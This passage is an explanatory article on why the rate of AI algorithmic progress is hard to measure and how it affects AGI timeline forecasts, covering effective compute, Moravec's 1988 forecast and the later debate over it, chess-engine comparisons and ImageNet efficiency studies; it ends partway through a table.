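# The rate of progress in AI algorithmic knowledge: why it is hard to measure and what that does to forecasts

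## What the variable is and how it enters a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves partly because developers train their systems with more computing power and partly because they learn to get more out of the computing power they have. Anyone who wants to forecast when AI will match people at most intellectual work has to project both. Computing power is easier to project. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (short for floating-point operations), used to train it, and someone who knows which chips a company ran, and for how long, can estimate that total. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research group updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable ones of their day) has grown 5× a year since 2020. A forecaster can extend that trend and debate how long it will continue.

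Know-how is harder to measure because it is unclear what unit to use. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, explained why the obvious candidates fail. Image recognition is scored in percentages, games in Elo ratings, and translation on other scales, and these units do not convert into one another. Even within one unit, equal gains can represent different amounts of progress. An image classifier that goes from 94.99% accuracy to 99.99% has cut its errors about 500-fold, while one that goes from 89% to 94%, also a five-point gain, has not quite halved them. Older branches of computer science have a cleaner measure, which is how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. For example, some methods take about n² steps to sort a list of n items, while quicksort takes about n log n on average. This measure is of little use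 for neural networks because they give only approximate answers to problems whose difficulty nobody can state so exactly.

Hernandez and Brown got around this by holding the result fixed and measuring the compute needed to reach it. If training a model to a certain accuracy took 100 units of compute one year and 50 units some time later, the methods have become twice as efficient, whatever units accuracy is measured in.

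Algorithmic knowledge is what people know about how to build AI systems. Nobody can observe it directly, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can graph it. Algorithmic progress, its measurable proxy, is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed result. Measurement can start only once some system has reached the result, so it misses what researchers learned in reaching it for the first time. Hernandez and Brown give the example of Go, where scaling up DQN, a 2013 game-playing system, to the level of the later AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. No series of measured training compute includes that saving. The proxy also includes things that are not algorithms in the ordinary sense, above all better training data, which is why some writers prefer the term "software progress".

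### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Measuring progress in units of compute makes sense only if compute and performance are related in some regular way. For language models they are. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a widely used one:

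L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word or word fragment. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion word fragments takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

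With a relation like this in hand, a researcher can express any improvement as an amount of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give the procedure:

1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and record its performance.
2. Train with the same compute C plus the improvement, and record the higher performance.
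3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A technique's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute an ordinary model would need to match a model improved by that technique. If the improved model does as well as an ordinary model with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Asking a model to think step by step has an estimated gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. A gain of 5 on one test doesn't mean the technique is as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with every task, whereas teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic. The gain also depends on which family of models is used for comparison.

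Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, illustrates algorithmic progress with a graph in a February 2026 essay, *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*. The horizontal axis is training compute, where each step is a tenfold increase, and the vertical axis is capability. The old method gives a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, because each level of capability now takes less compute. The horizontal distance between the lines is the compute-equivalent gain, and the vertical distance is the extra capability the better method gets from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats the two distances as separate ways to estimate progress.

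The picture leads to the quantity that forecasters use:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms. The reference year is part of the unit, as it is for prices adjusted for inflation.

Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of this kind, which they called speculative. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and by their measurements methods became about 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of about 7.5 million times. They asked readers to imagine scaling up 2012 models to 2018 capabilities with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

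Multiplying like this assumes that the line moves left by the same distance everywhere. If the line also gets steeper, no single gain applies at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and find that it grows with scale for some major innovations.

### From halving times to yearly factors

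Researchers often report algorithmic progress as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. Forecasts run in years, so they need a yearly factor. If the requirement halves every T months, it halves 12/T times in a year, and efficiency grows each year by

2^(12/T)

Hernandez and Brown estimated that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, which is 2^0.75, or 1.68×, a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 8 months for language models, or 2.83× a year. Their 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 5.3× and 1.8× a year.

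| Halving time | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41× | 0.15 | 32× |
| 16 months | 1.68× | 0.23 | 181× |
| 12 months | 2× | 0.30 | 1,024× |
| 8 months | 2.83× | 0.45 | 32,768× |
| 4 months | 8× | 0.90 | about 1 billion× |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The last column matters most because cutting the halving time in half squares the total gain. Two halving times that look fairly close in months can therefore imply very different gains after a decade.

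### The simplest forecast

Suppose a forecaster has decided how much effective compute it would take to train some future system. The time left is then a distance divided by a speed:

years remaining = log(requirement / present effective compute) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

Effective compute grows each year by the growth factor for training compute times the factor for algorithmic progress, so the logarithms of the two factors add. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits the growth of training compute into growth in operations per dollar and growth in dollars spent, which gives three growth rates to add. Davidson used this framework to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The best guess was that this would require four orders of magnitude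 more effective compute. In a toy model, effective compute grew by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition would take eight years. Fuller versions of the model let the growth rate change as spending reaches its limits and AI begins to help with the research.

An invented example shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress affects a forecast. Suppose the system requires 10^34 FLOP with today's methods, the largest training run today uses 10^27, and training compute grows 3× a year. The gap is seven orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress is 1.68× a year, effective compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and the system arrives in 10 years. At 2.83×, it arrives in about 7.5.

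The underlying error is larger than the two-and-a-half-year difference in dates suggests. A forecaster who uses 1.68 when the truth is 2.83 understates effective compute by a factor of 1.68 after one year, 13 after five and 181 after ten. Rapid growth in training compute hides most of this error because it covers much of the distance whatever happens to methods. If training compute stopped growing, the same two rates would give 31 years and 15.5 years. The algorithmic factor therefore matters most when money or electricity runs short. An error in the rate also shifts the date more when the target is further away, whereas a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date in the example by about 1.4 years at the slower rate, regardless of the distance.

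Real uncertainty about the rate is much wider than the gap between 1.68 and 2.83. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess is about 10× a year when training after the first large run on text is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. In the invented example, 2× a year gives 9 years and 50× gives a little over 3.

Forecasters have used this conversion widely. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute, and Davidson's model adopted this method to set its compute requirement. The method assumes, as Davidson states, that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train the system with the reference year's methods, and that later discoveries only reduce that amount. Someone who thinks that a necessary idea is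 still missing, and that no amount of compute would make up for it, has no requirement to put into the formula.

### A rate found by subtraction

Nothing measures algorithmic progress directly, so researchers normally estimate how much AI has improved, estimate how much of the improvement extra compute would have produced by itself, and attribute the rest to better methods. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compare this to how economists measure productivity. Economists subtract the growth in working hours and capital from the growth in output and call the remainder total factor productivity, or the Solow residual. RAND, the research organisation, describes it as generally the best proxy for pure technological progress. In the simplest AI version, capability is C = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the state of algorithms,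 so A is calculated by dividing C by T.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show the subtraction in full. Their measure of performance is the time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time. Their formula is

growth of algorithms = (growth of time horizon / returns to compute) − growth of training compute

with all growth rates in logarithms. "Returns to compute" is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same, and they put it at about 0.45. In round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months then implies that effective compute grew nearly 14-fold a year. If training compute grew 4×, algorithms must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. The estimate that Whitfill and colleagues made from their own data is close to that, at 3.5×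 a year, but with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×.

In the same arithmetic, every error in compute or performance carries over into the estimate for algorithms, which is why the interval is so wide. If training compute grew 5× a year, the residual drops from 3.4× to 2.7×. If the returns to compute are 0.6 instead of 0.45, it drops to 1.8×. The 0.45 figure comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

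When algorithmic progress is measured by subtracting the effect of compute from total progress, the remainder also includes anything else that changed over the period. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) does this subtraction for the time people take to complete consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI help. The total effect of newer models was 0.083, of which compute explained 0.048, and the remaining 0.035 counts as algorithmic progress. By the paper's own description, that remainder includes users getting better at working with the models, which is a real gain but doesn't come from better training methods.

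Compute and methods also do not vary independently. Ho and colleagues note that developers scaled up their models and improved their algorithms over the same years, so the data contain few cases where one changed without the other. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that outsiders cannot observe part of a developer's algorithmic quality, and that this part may influence how much compute the developer uses. If it does, the estimated returns to compute will be biased, and collecting more data of the same kind would not correct them.

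Estimating the rate of algorithmic progress requires each model's training compute, a score for its performance and a date. Attempts to measure the rate have had trouble with all three. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce. Benchmarks, the standard tests that supply the scores, tend to become too easy before they have covered enough years to show a trend, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. Dates can distort the estimate when two models are released close together. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho sets such results aside as dubious outliers.

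## Moravec's 1988 forecast and the dispute over whether knowledge can be graphed

Decades before anyone measured algorithmic progress, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast when human-level machines would arrive. His forecast, in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), relied on a graph of how much computation a dollar buys and an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. It had no term for how fast people learn to build AI. Yudkowsky later used it as the opening example in an argument that such forecasts cannot work, because the missing term matters and nobody knows what value to give it.

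### From the retina to the whole brain

In the early 1970s most AI researchers thought their computers were already fast enough. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the field's founders, believed AI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy joking that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was working on computer vision, and the laboratory's machine could not process even simple stereo images in real time. The rest of the nervous system's work was clearly even further beyond the machine's abilities, and Moravec set out to estimate how far.

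The book's estimate starts from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its circuitry well and robot vision programs do a similar job. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the arithmetic. A human retina makes about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10^9, operations a second. For the 1988 book, Moravec multiplied this by about 10,000, based on the number of neurons in the whole brain, to get 10^13 operations a second.

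The forecast also depended on the price of computing. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that computing power per dollar had grown a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. The 1988 book projected that, if this trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Because the trend is exponential, errors in estimating the brain's computing power have a limited effect on the forecast date. An estimate that is ten times too low delays the date by less than seven years.

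The hardware projection held up well. McCarthy, who read the manuscript for Harvard University Press, called the extrapolations "rather dull, though not inaccurate" in *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986). In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations a second. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) cites a 2022 graphics card that does about 8 × 10^13 low-precision operations a second and costs $2,000 to $4,000. That card may already meet the $1,000 target in 1988 dollars.

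### Where the knowledge was supposed to come from

Moravec assumed, explicitly by 1998, that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines, though he did not think that fast computers would become intelligent by themselves. His evidence came from tasks such as reading printed text. Good programs for reading print appeared in the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 million instructions a second, and programs that could learn new typefaces appeared once computers passed 100 million. If this pattern holds generally, a forecaster does not need to graph knowledge separately, because the hardware graph already accounts for it.

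The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had kept pace with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because computing power seemed to limit progress there. They worked instead on problems they thought depended on how much their programs knew. Hanson saw no particular reason to expect progress on such problems to follow computer speed.

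Moravec replied that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances, and offered a toy model. A thousand researchers each have a computer costing $100,000 a year. The computing power this money buys doubles every year and must grow a millionfold, so they succeed in year 20. If their sponsor instead fires all but ten and gives each of them a $10 million machine, the hardware is powerful enough in year 14. Moravec argued that many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he doubted that ten people could make the necessary discoveries in that time.

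That concession makes knowledge a separate requirement in the forecast again. Moravec had neither of the two things that Hanson, in response, said the model needed: a production function (a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers with given machines will produce) and the number of successes that AI requires.

Disagreement over the brain estimate was a minor problem by comparison. In 1998 Moravec raised the figure to 10^14 by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of neuron count. Anders Sandberg, another commentator in the exchange, counted signals between clusters of brain cells and got 10^16. Moravec believed that computing power per dollar was then doubling every year, and at that rate the hundredfold difference amounts to less than seven years.

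### Did Moravec predict 2010?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, presents the dispute as an imaginary conversation set in 1988. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the general abilities of a human mind.) The fictional Moravec predicts human-level AI in "2010 or thereabouts". If the real Moravec had made this forecast, it would have been wrong by a wide margin.

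The book gives later dates. Moravec writes in its opening line, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that he believes robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. The publisher's description mentions human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, went back to the text during the discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue. He took the forty-year figure to refer to the power of a personal computer, and the fifty-year figure to machines surpassing people in every important way.

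Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the 2010 date came from the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer, which concerns only hardware. He read Moravec as expecting transformative effects between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised the argument by 1998, after ten more years had passed. However, in 1991 Moravec was already repeating the 10^13 figure and predicting robots that reason like people for 2030–2040. The 2010 date discussed in the dialogue therefore seems to have been a forecast about supercomputers rather than minds.

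This weakens the historical part of Yudkowsky's case, since the dialogue's subtitle calls biological forecasting "The Trick That Never Works". Neither 2028 nor 2038 has arrived. Christiano also objected that anyone who says a forecasting method fails should compare it with the alternatives, and thought that biological forecasts had done relatively well. Carl Shulman, an AI forecasting researcher, defended Moravec's methods more cautiously, saying they looked good given how hard the problem is, although AI was years behind the predicted capabilities and the fall in computing prices had slowed.

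### Yudkowsky's three factors

The main argument does not depend on what Moravec said about 2010. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky makes the date of AGI depend on three factors:

1. the computing power available over time, which forecasters can graph and which has grown steadily;
2. the rate of progress in knowledge of cognition and algorithms, which is "much harder to quantify";
3. a function that gives the computing power needed to build AGI at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing".

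In symbols, let C(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the computing power that people with that knowledge would need. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec graphed C(t) and used the brain's 10^13 operations a second in place of R. But R changes as people learn more. Yudkowsky argues that someone who understood intelligence well could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses, while people who understand little might need far more. Moravec's figure is the speed needed to run a mind, whereas modern forecasts usually estimate how many operations it takes to train one.

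In the 1976 notes *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy allowed that the ideas of the time might fail even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. These views are consistent if the requirement depends mostly on knowledge, and they leave a range of at least nine orders of magnitude for R.

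Yudkowsky questions whether the brain's computing power is the relevant figure. He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use both energy and computation differently from brains. A neuron usually fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, whereas a chip can perform a billion steps in sequence in that time.

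Yudkowsky concludes that ignorance of any one factor invalidates the prediction. One of his complaints is that the growth rate of knowledge is hard to measure. The other is that the value of R for AGI is unknown, and measuring the growth rate would not reveal it. The dialogue illustrates the difference with a joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone who knew this law was exactly true could not predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum.

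Hernandez and Brown's method partly addresses the complaint about the rate. But it works only for results that somebody has already achieved, so it could not measure R for AGI or how quickly that R was falling.

In the earlier invented example, a system that required 10^34 FLOP was 10 years away at the slower rate of algorithmic progress. If the requirement could be anything from 10^30 to 10^38 FLOP, the wait is between about 4 and 16 years, even though the forecaster knows the growth rate exactly.

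The example also shows that Yudkowsky's conclusion goes too far. A forecaster who doesn't know R can't give a precise date, but one who can put limits on R can still put limits on the date. Yudkowsky supplies one limit himself when he insists that a skilled enough builder needs less computing power than the brain. But that limit applies to builders with excellent knowledge, and the people who first build AGI may know much less.

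### Compute as the main input

Shulman replied that forecasters should use everything they know about the inputs to AI research, which are computing power, human labour and time. He argued that compute deserves "pride of place" because it has changed most, growing by many orders of magnitude while the labour applied to AI grew by only a few. Compute also contributes indirectly, since researchers with more of it can run more experiments and develop methods that would have been pointless on smaller machines.

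Shulman also argued for limits on R. Evolution produced human intelligence with a finite amount of trial and error, which makes extremely high estimates of the requirement implausible. A system with less computing power than an insect's brain is also unlikely to be an AGI. If the requirement lies between these limits, a rapid expansion of compute will cross a large part of the range within a few years, so those years should get a large share of the probability. When the growth of compute slows, the chance of AGI in any given year should fall.

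Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected to comparing compute with labour. She argued that the number of researchers determines how fast algorithms improve, so "Labor held constant is not the same as algorithms held constant." For example, if a fixed group of 1,000 researchers halves the compute requirement every year, algorithms become 1,024 times as efficient after ten years. Slow growth in the number of researchers therefore does not show that algorithms contributed little.

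Shulman agreed that if compute and labour had always grown together, history alone could not separate their effects. But forecasters can run old software on new machines and new software on old ones, or look at what happened after sudden changes in the supply of hardware. Shulman thought such evidence tended to show that hardware was responsible for more of the progress, especially if software improvements that depended on better hardware were counted as hardware progress.

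Kosoy then asked whether this could be true of the large steps in AI. Could alpha-beta pruning, a classic method of searching through possible moves, match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute? Could ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, be scaled up to compete with GPT-3?

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, proposed a model that accepts these examples but still attributes most progress to compute. In this model, each algorithm improves with more compute within a certain range, beyond which returns drop steeply. New algorithms use compute somewhat more efficiently, but their main advantage is a wider range. The gap between old and new algorithms may be modest where both work, and Xu would count only this gap as the contribution of algorithms. He would count the gains from using far more compute than the old algorithm could handle mainly as hardware progress,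 even though the new algorithm "unlocked" them.

That is a rule for dividing credit, and a forecaster could reasonably choose another. Forecasts depend more on the assumption that researchers will find a new algorithm each time an old one stops yielding gains. Kosoy found this assumption suspicious, since nothing guarantees that performance will follow one smooth curve across very different algorithms. Without such a curve, a requirement stated in effective compute may be meaningless.

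### Old and new chess programs

The participants could test some of this with chess, because old programs still run and every program gets an Elo rating, a score calculated from its results against other players. Hippke ran the tests, starting with modern software on old hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish, running on an ordinary desktop chip from 1994, reached the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, put Stockfish 8 at about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop.

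These tests did not run an old program on new hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano proposed testing an old program and a new one, each on both old and new hardware. He suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old program, since its makers had presumably used their hardware well. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes how Hippke took up the request.

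In the discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano compared Fritz with Stockfish 8. He avoided newer programs that use neural networks because they benefit from the compute used to develop them, and he wanted to isolate the compute used during play. A team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner if it had modern software, or far more than 1,000 times less if it had the old software and modern hardware. By this measure, hardware contributed several times as much as software.

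Christiano describes the gap as 20 years of chess progress. A 50-fold gain over 20 years means the compute requirement halved about every 3.5 years, an efficiency gain of 1.22× a year. The same calculation gives at least 1.41× a year for hardware. Hernandez and Brown estimated 1.68× a year for image recognition.

If the target is instead the playing strength of 2015, Christiano found that software looked far more important, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance." Although both comparisons use the same programs and machines, the compute-equivalent gain is about 50 at the 1995 level and enormous or undefined at the 2015 level. This fits Xu's model, in which Fritz would be past the range where extra compute helps much.

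Charlie Steiner, another participant, wrote down a rough formula that shows how this can happen. Leaving out all constants, suppose that

Elo = log(log(compute)) + t

where t is time and stands for steady improvement in software. If compute grows exponentially, log(compute) is proportional to t, and with suitable units the formula becomes Elo = log(t) + t. The rate of improvement is then 1/t + 1, where 1/t comes from hardware and 1 from software. Hardware dominates at first, software dominates later, and neither trend has changed. Steiner was fitting the curve by eye and warned that other problems might behave differently, but the formula shows why a single percentage for software's share of progress can mislead.

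The right comparison depends on the forecaster's purpose. Christiano wanted to know how far ahead a team with much better methods would be, and the 50-fold figure is the answer for a team that brought 20 years of chess progress back to 1995. Someone trying to predict when AGI will arrive is more like a person in 1995 trying to predict when chess programs as strong as those of 2015 would arrive. Current methods have not reached the target, and the gain measured on old targets may greatly understate what new methods will do.

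### Predicting a rate without predicting the ideas

McCarthy's joke about Newtons and Einsteins reflects a more general argument against forecasting knowledge. Nobody can describe a discovery in advance without already having made it, so if AGI depends on future discoveries, it seems nobody can say when it will come.

The argument is convincing about the content of discoveries but weaker about their rate. In an example from Moravec's 1998 paper, experienced engineers warned in the mid-1970s that chips could not shrink much further because of heat, impurities and the wavelength of light. Other engineers solved these problems, and computing power per dollar grew faster than before. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have been right without knowing any of the solutions. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* notes that the book discusses the problems AI has to solve and hardly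 mentions methods. It suggests that this may be the better way to forecast over decades, since a rate of progress can persist when methods change.

Such trends sometimes stop. According to the same review, ways of using a computer changed completely about once a decade, from punched cards to windows and menus, and Moravec expected this to continue. But desktop computers still work much as they did in the late 1980s.

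The size of the steps partly determines how predictable the rate of progress is. Suppose AGI needs five great insights, which arrive at random, one every ten years on average. The expected wait is 50 years, with a standard deviation of about 22. If it instead needs 500 small improvements that arrive at random, ten a year on average, the expected wait is still 50 years, but the standard deviation is only a little over two. Moravec's picture of hundreds of thousands of workers making "frequent small and occasional large contributions" suggests a fairly steady rate, while McCarthy's joke implies long and irregular waits.

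Both calculations take the number of discoveries still needed as given. A forecaster who has measured a steady rate of improvement for twenty years still has to estimate whether 500 or 5,000 more discoveries are needed. If it is 5,000, the expected wait is 500 years.

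## ImageNet: how much compute it takes to match an old result

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked beyond chess for a pattern across logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Grace estimated that, overall, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware.

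The results behind that estimate are hard to convert into compute saved. Each year, chess programs gained about 50 Elo points, Go programs gained about one stone (the unit in which Go players give handicaps), and the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits. Converting Elo points into compute requires knowing how many points a doubling of compute adds, and Grace found the evidence on this very noisy. The choice of unit can also determine whether progress seems to be speeding up. If a chess program keeps doubling in speed, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises in a straight line.

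Progress in mixed integer programming, a technique for planning and scheduling problems, was easier to measure. Successive versions of commercial software could run the same problems on the same hardware, and Grace found that their speed had roughly doubled every year. Hernandez and Brown extended this series and found that speed doubled every 13 months over about 20 years, although the test was designed by the head of a company that sells such software. Hernandez and Brown then applied the same approach to neural networks.

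### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, chose ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A network learns from about 1.28 million of them and then sorts new ones into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did far better than anything before it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, wrote in an email reproduced in Grace's report that its error rate was 15% when everyone else's was 25%.

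The copy of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, which means that the right category was among its five guesses 79.1% of the time. They made this the target. They trained later networks on the same images, mostly using public code, and counted the compute each network had used by the time it matched AlexNet. For comparing networks, the formula is

compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes

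AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion to match AlexNet's result. Each pass covers the same images, so the compute requirement fell by a factor of (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44, in seven years. Hernandez and Brown reported this as a halving every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient.

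The compute required fell less steadily than a single rate suggests. In OpenAI's dated list of record-holders, GoogLeNet cut the requirement 4.3-fold in September 2014, and no network beat it until MobileNet reached an 11-fold reduction in April 2017. ShuffleNet reached 21-fold less than three months later.

The trend follows only these record-holders, and some more accurate classifiers did worse by this measure. The 2014 network VGG-11 finished training with 86.8% top-5 accuracy but needed nearly 1.4 times AlexNet's compute to reach AlexNet's 79.1%. Researchers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, so only AlexNet had been tuned for 79.1%. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought that tuning the later networks more could only have increased the gain.

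Other details of the training also affected the result. AlexNet's accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 79.1% in the last 28 of its 90 passes. If its designers had stopped after 62 passes, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The later networks were sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how much a network's weights change at each step. Under the standard schedule, many of them reached the target on the 31st pass, just after the learning rate dropped tenfold. Lowering the rate gradually often multiplied the measured efficiency by two to four, with little effect on final accuracy.

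The count also leaves out the compute used to find a good design. EfficientNet came from an automated search through many possible networks, and only its final training run counts towards the 44×.

### Faster progress in translation and games

Hernandez and Brown made rougher estimates for a few other results. The yearly factors below follow from the savings and halving times they reported.

| Result to match | Newer system | Compute saved | Period | Halving time | Yearly factor |
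|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | EfficientNet | 44× | 7 years | 16 months | 1.68× |
| ResNet-50 (images) | EfficientNet | 10× | 4 years | 17 months | 1.63× |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months | 4× |
| GNMT (translation) | Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months | 8× |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months | 8× |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days | over 15,000× |

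The translation figures come from published numbers rather than from retraining the models. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, passed Seq2Seq's score about a fifth of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, so it needed about 1/61 as much compute.

The figures for Go and for Dota 2, a team video game, are weaker evidence about the field as a whole. In each case one research group was improving its own recent system, and Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing these rates with the others. The makers of Dota 2 also changed the game about every two weeks while OpenAI Five was training, and part of the compute saved in the second run was compute the first run had used to adapt to those changes. The dates are uncertain too, since OpenAI's summary puts the second system three months after the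 first instead of two, which lowers the yearly factor from 15,625 (5^6) to 625 (5^4).

### A formula fitted to 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, went back to ImageNet with a different method. They retrained nothing. They collected the published accuracy of 124 networks, along with each one's year, training compute and number of training images, and fitted a formula to them:

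accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × log(compute)

D = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × log(data)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C and D are the logarithms of effective compute and effective data, measured in multiples of AlexNet's compute and data. Accuracy is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is right.

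The rate of progress comes from comparing a₂ with a₃. In the fitted formula, one year of better methods raises C by 0.159, and each unit of log(compute) raises it by 0.154. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as adding 0.159/0.154 = 1.03 units of log(compute), which multiplies compute by e^1.03 ≈ 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to random resamples of the data to see how much this result depended on the particular networks included. The average halving time for the compute needed to match a given result was 8.95 months (95% interval 3.55 to 25.4 months), which is equivalent to a 2.5× reduction per year (1.4× to 10×).

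They also divided the credit for higher accuracy between compute, data and algorithms. Each input's contribution depends on what has already changed. Better methods, for example, add more accuracy to a network with little compute than to one that is already near its best. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore imagined replacing an old network's compute, data and year with a new network's, one at a time, in all six possible orders. Each input's share, known as its Shapley value, is its average contribution over the six orders.

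*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes roughly 45% of the overall improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The shares vary a lot with the networks compared. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network trained on far more images. The data share is especially uncertain. In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the two authors noted that more than half of the networks had used exactly the same training images. The algorithm share is again a remainder, consisting of whatever improvement the year explains beyond compute and data.

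### Harder targets give faster rates

Erdil and Besiroglu mainly criticized the earlier method because its answer depends on the accuracy target. They showed this by calculating a halving time for each of five levels of top-1 accuracy. The yearly factors are converted from their halving times.

| Accuracy to match | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
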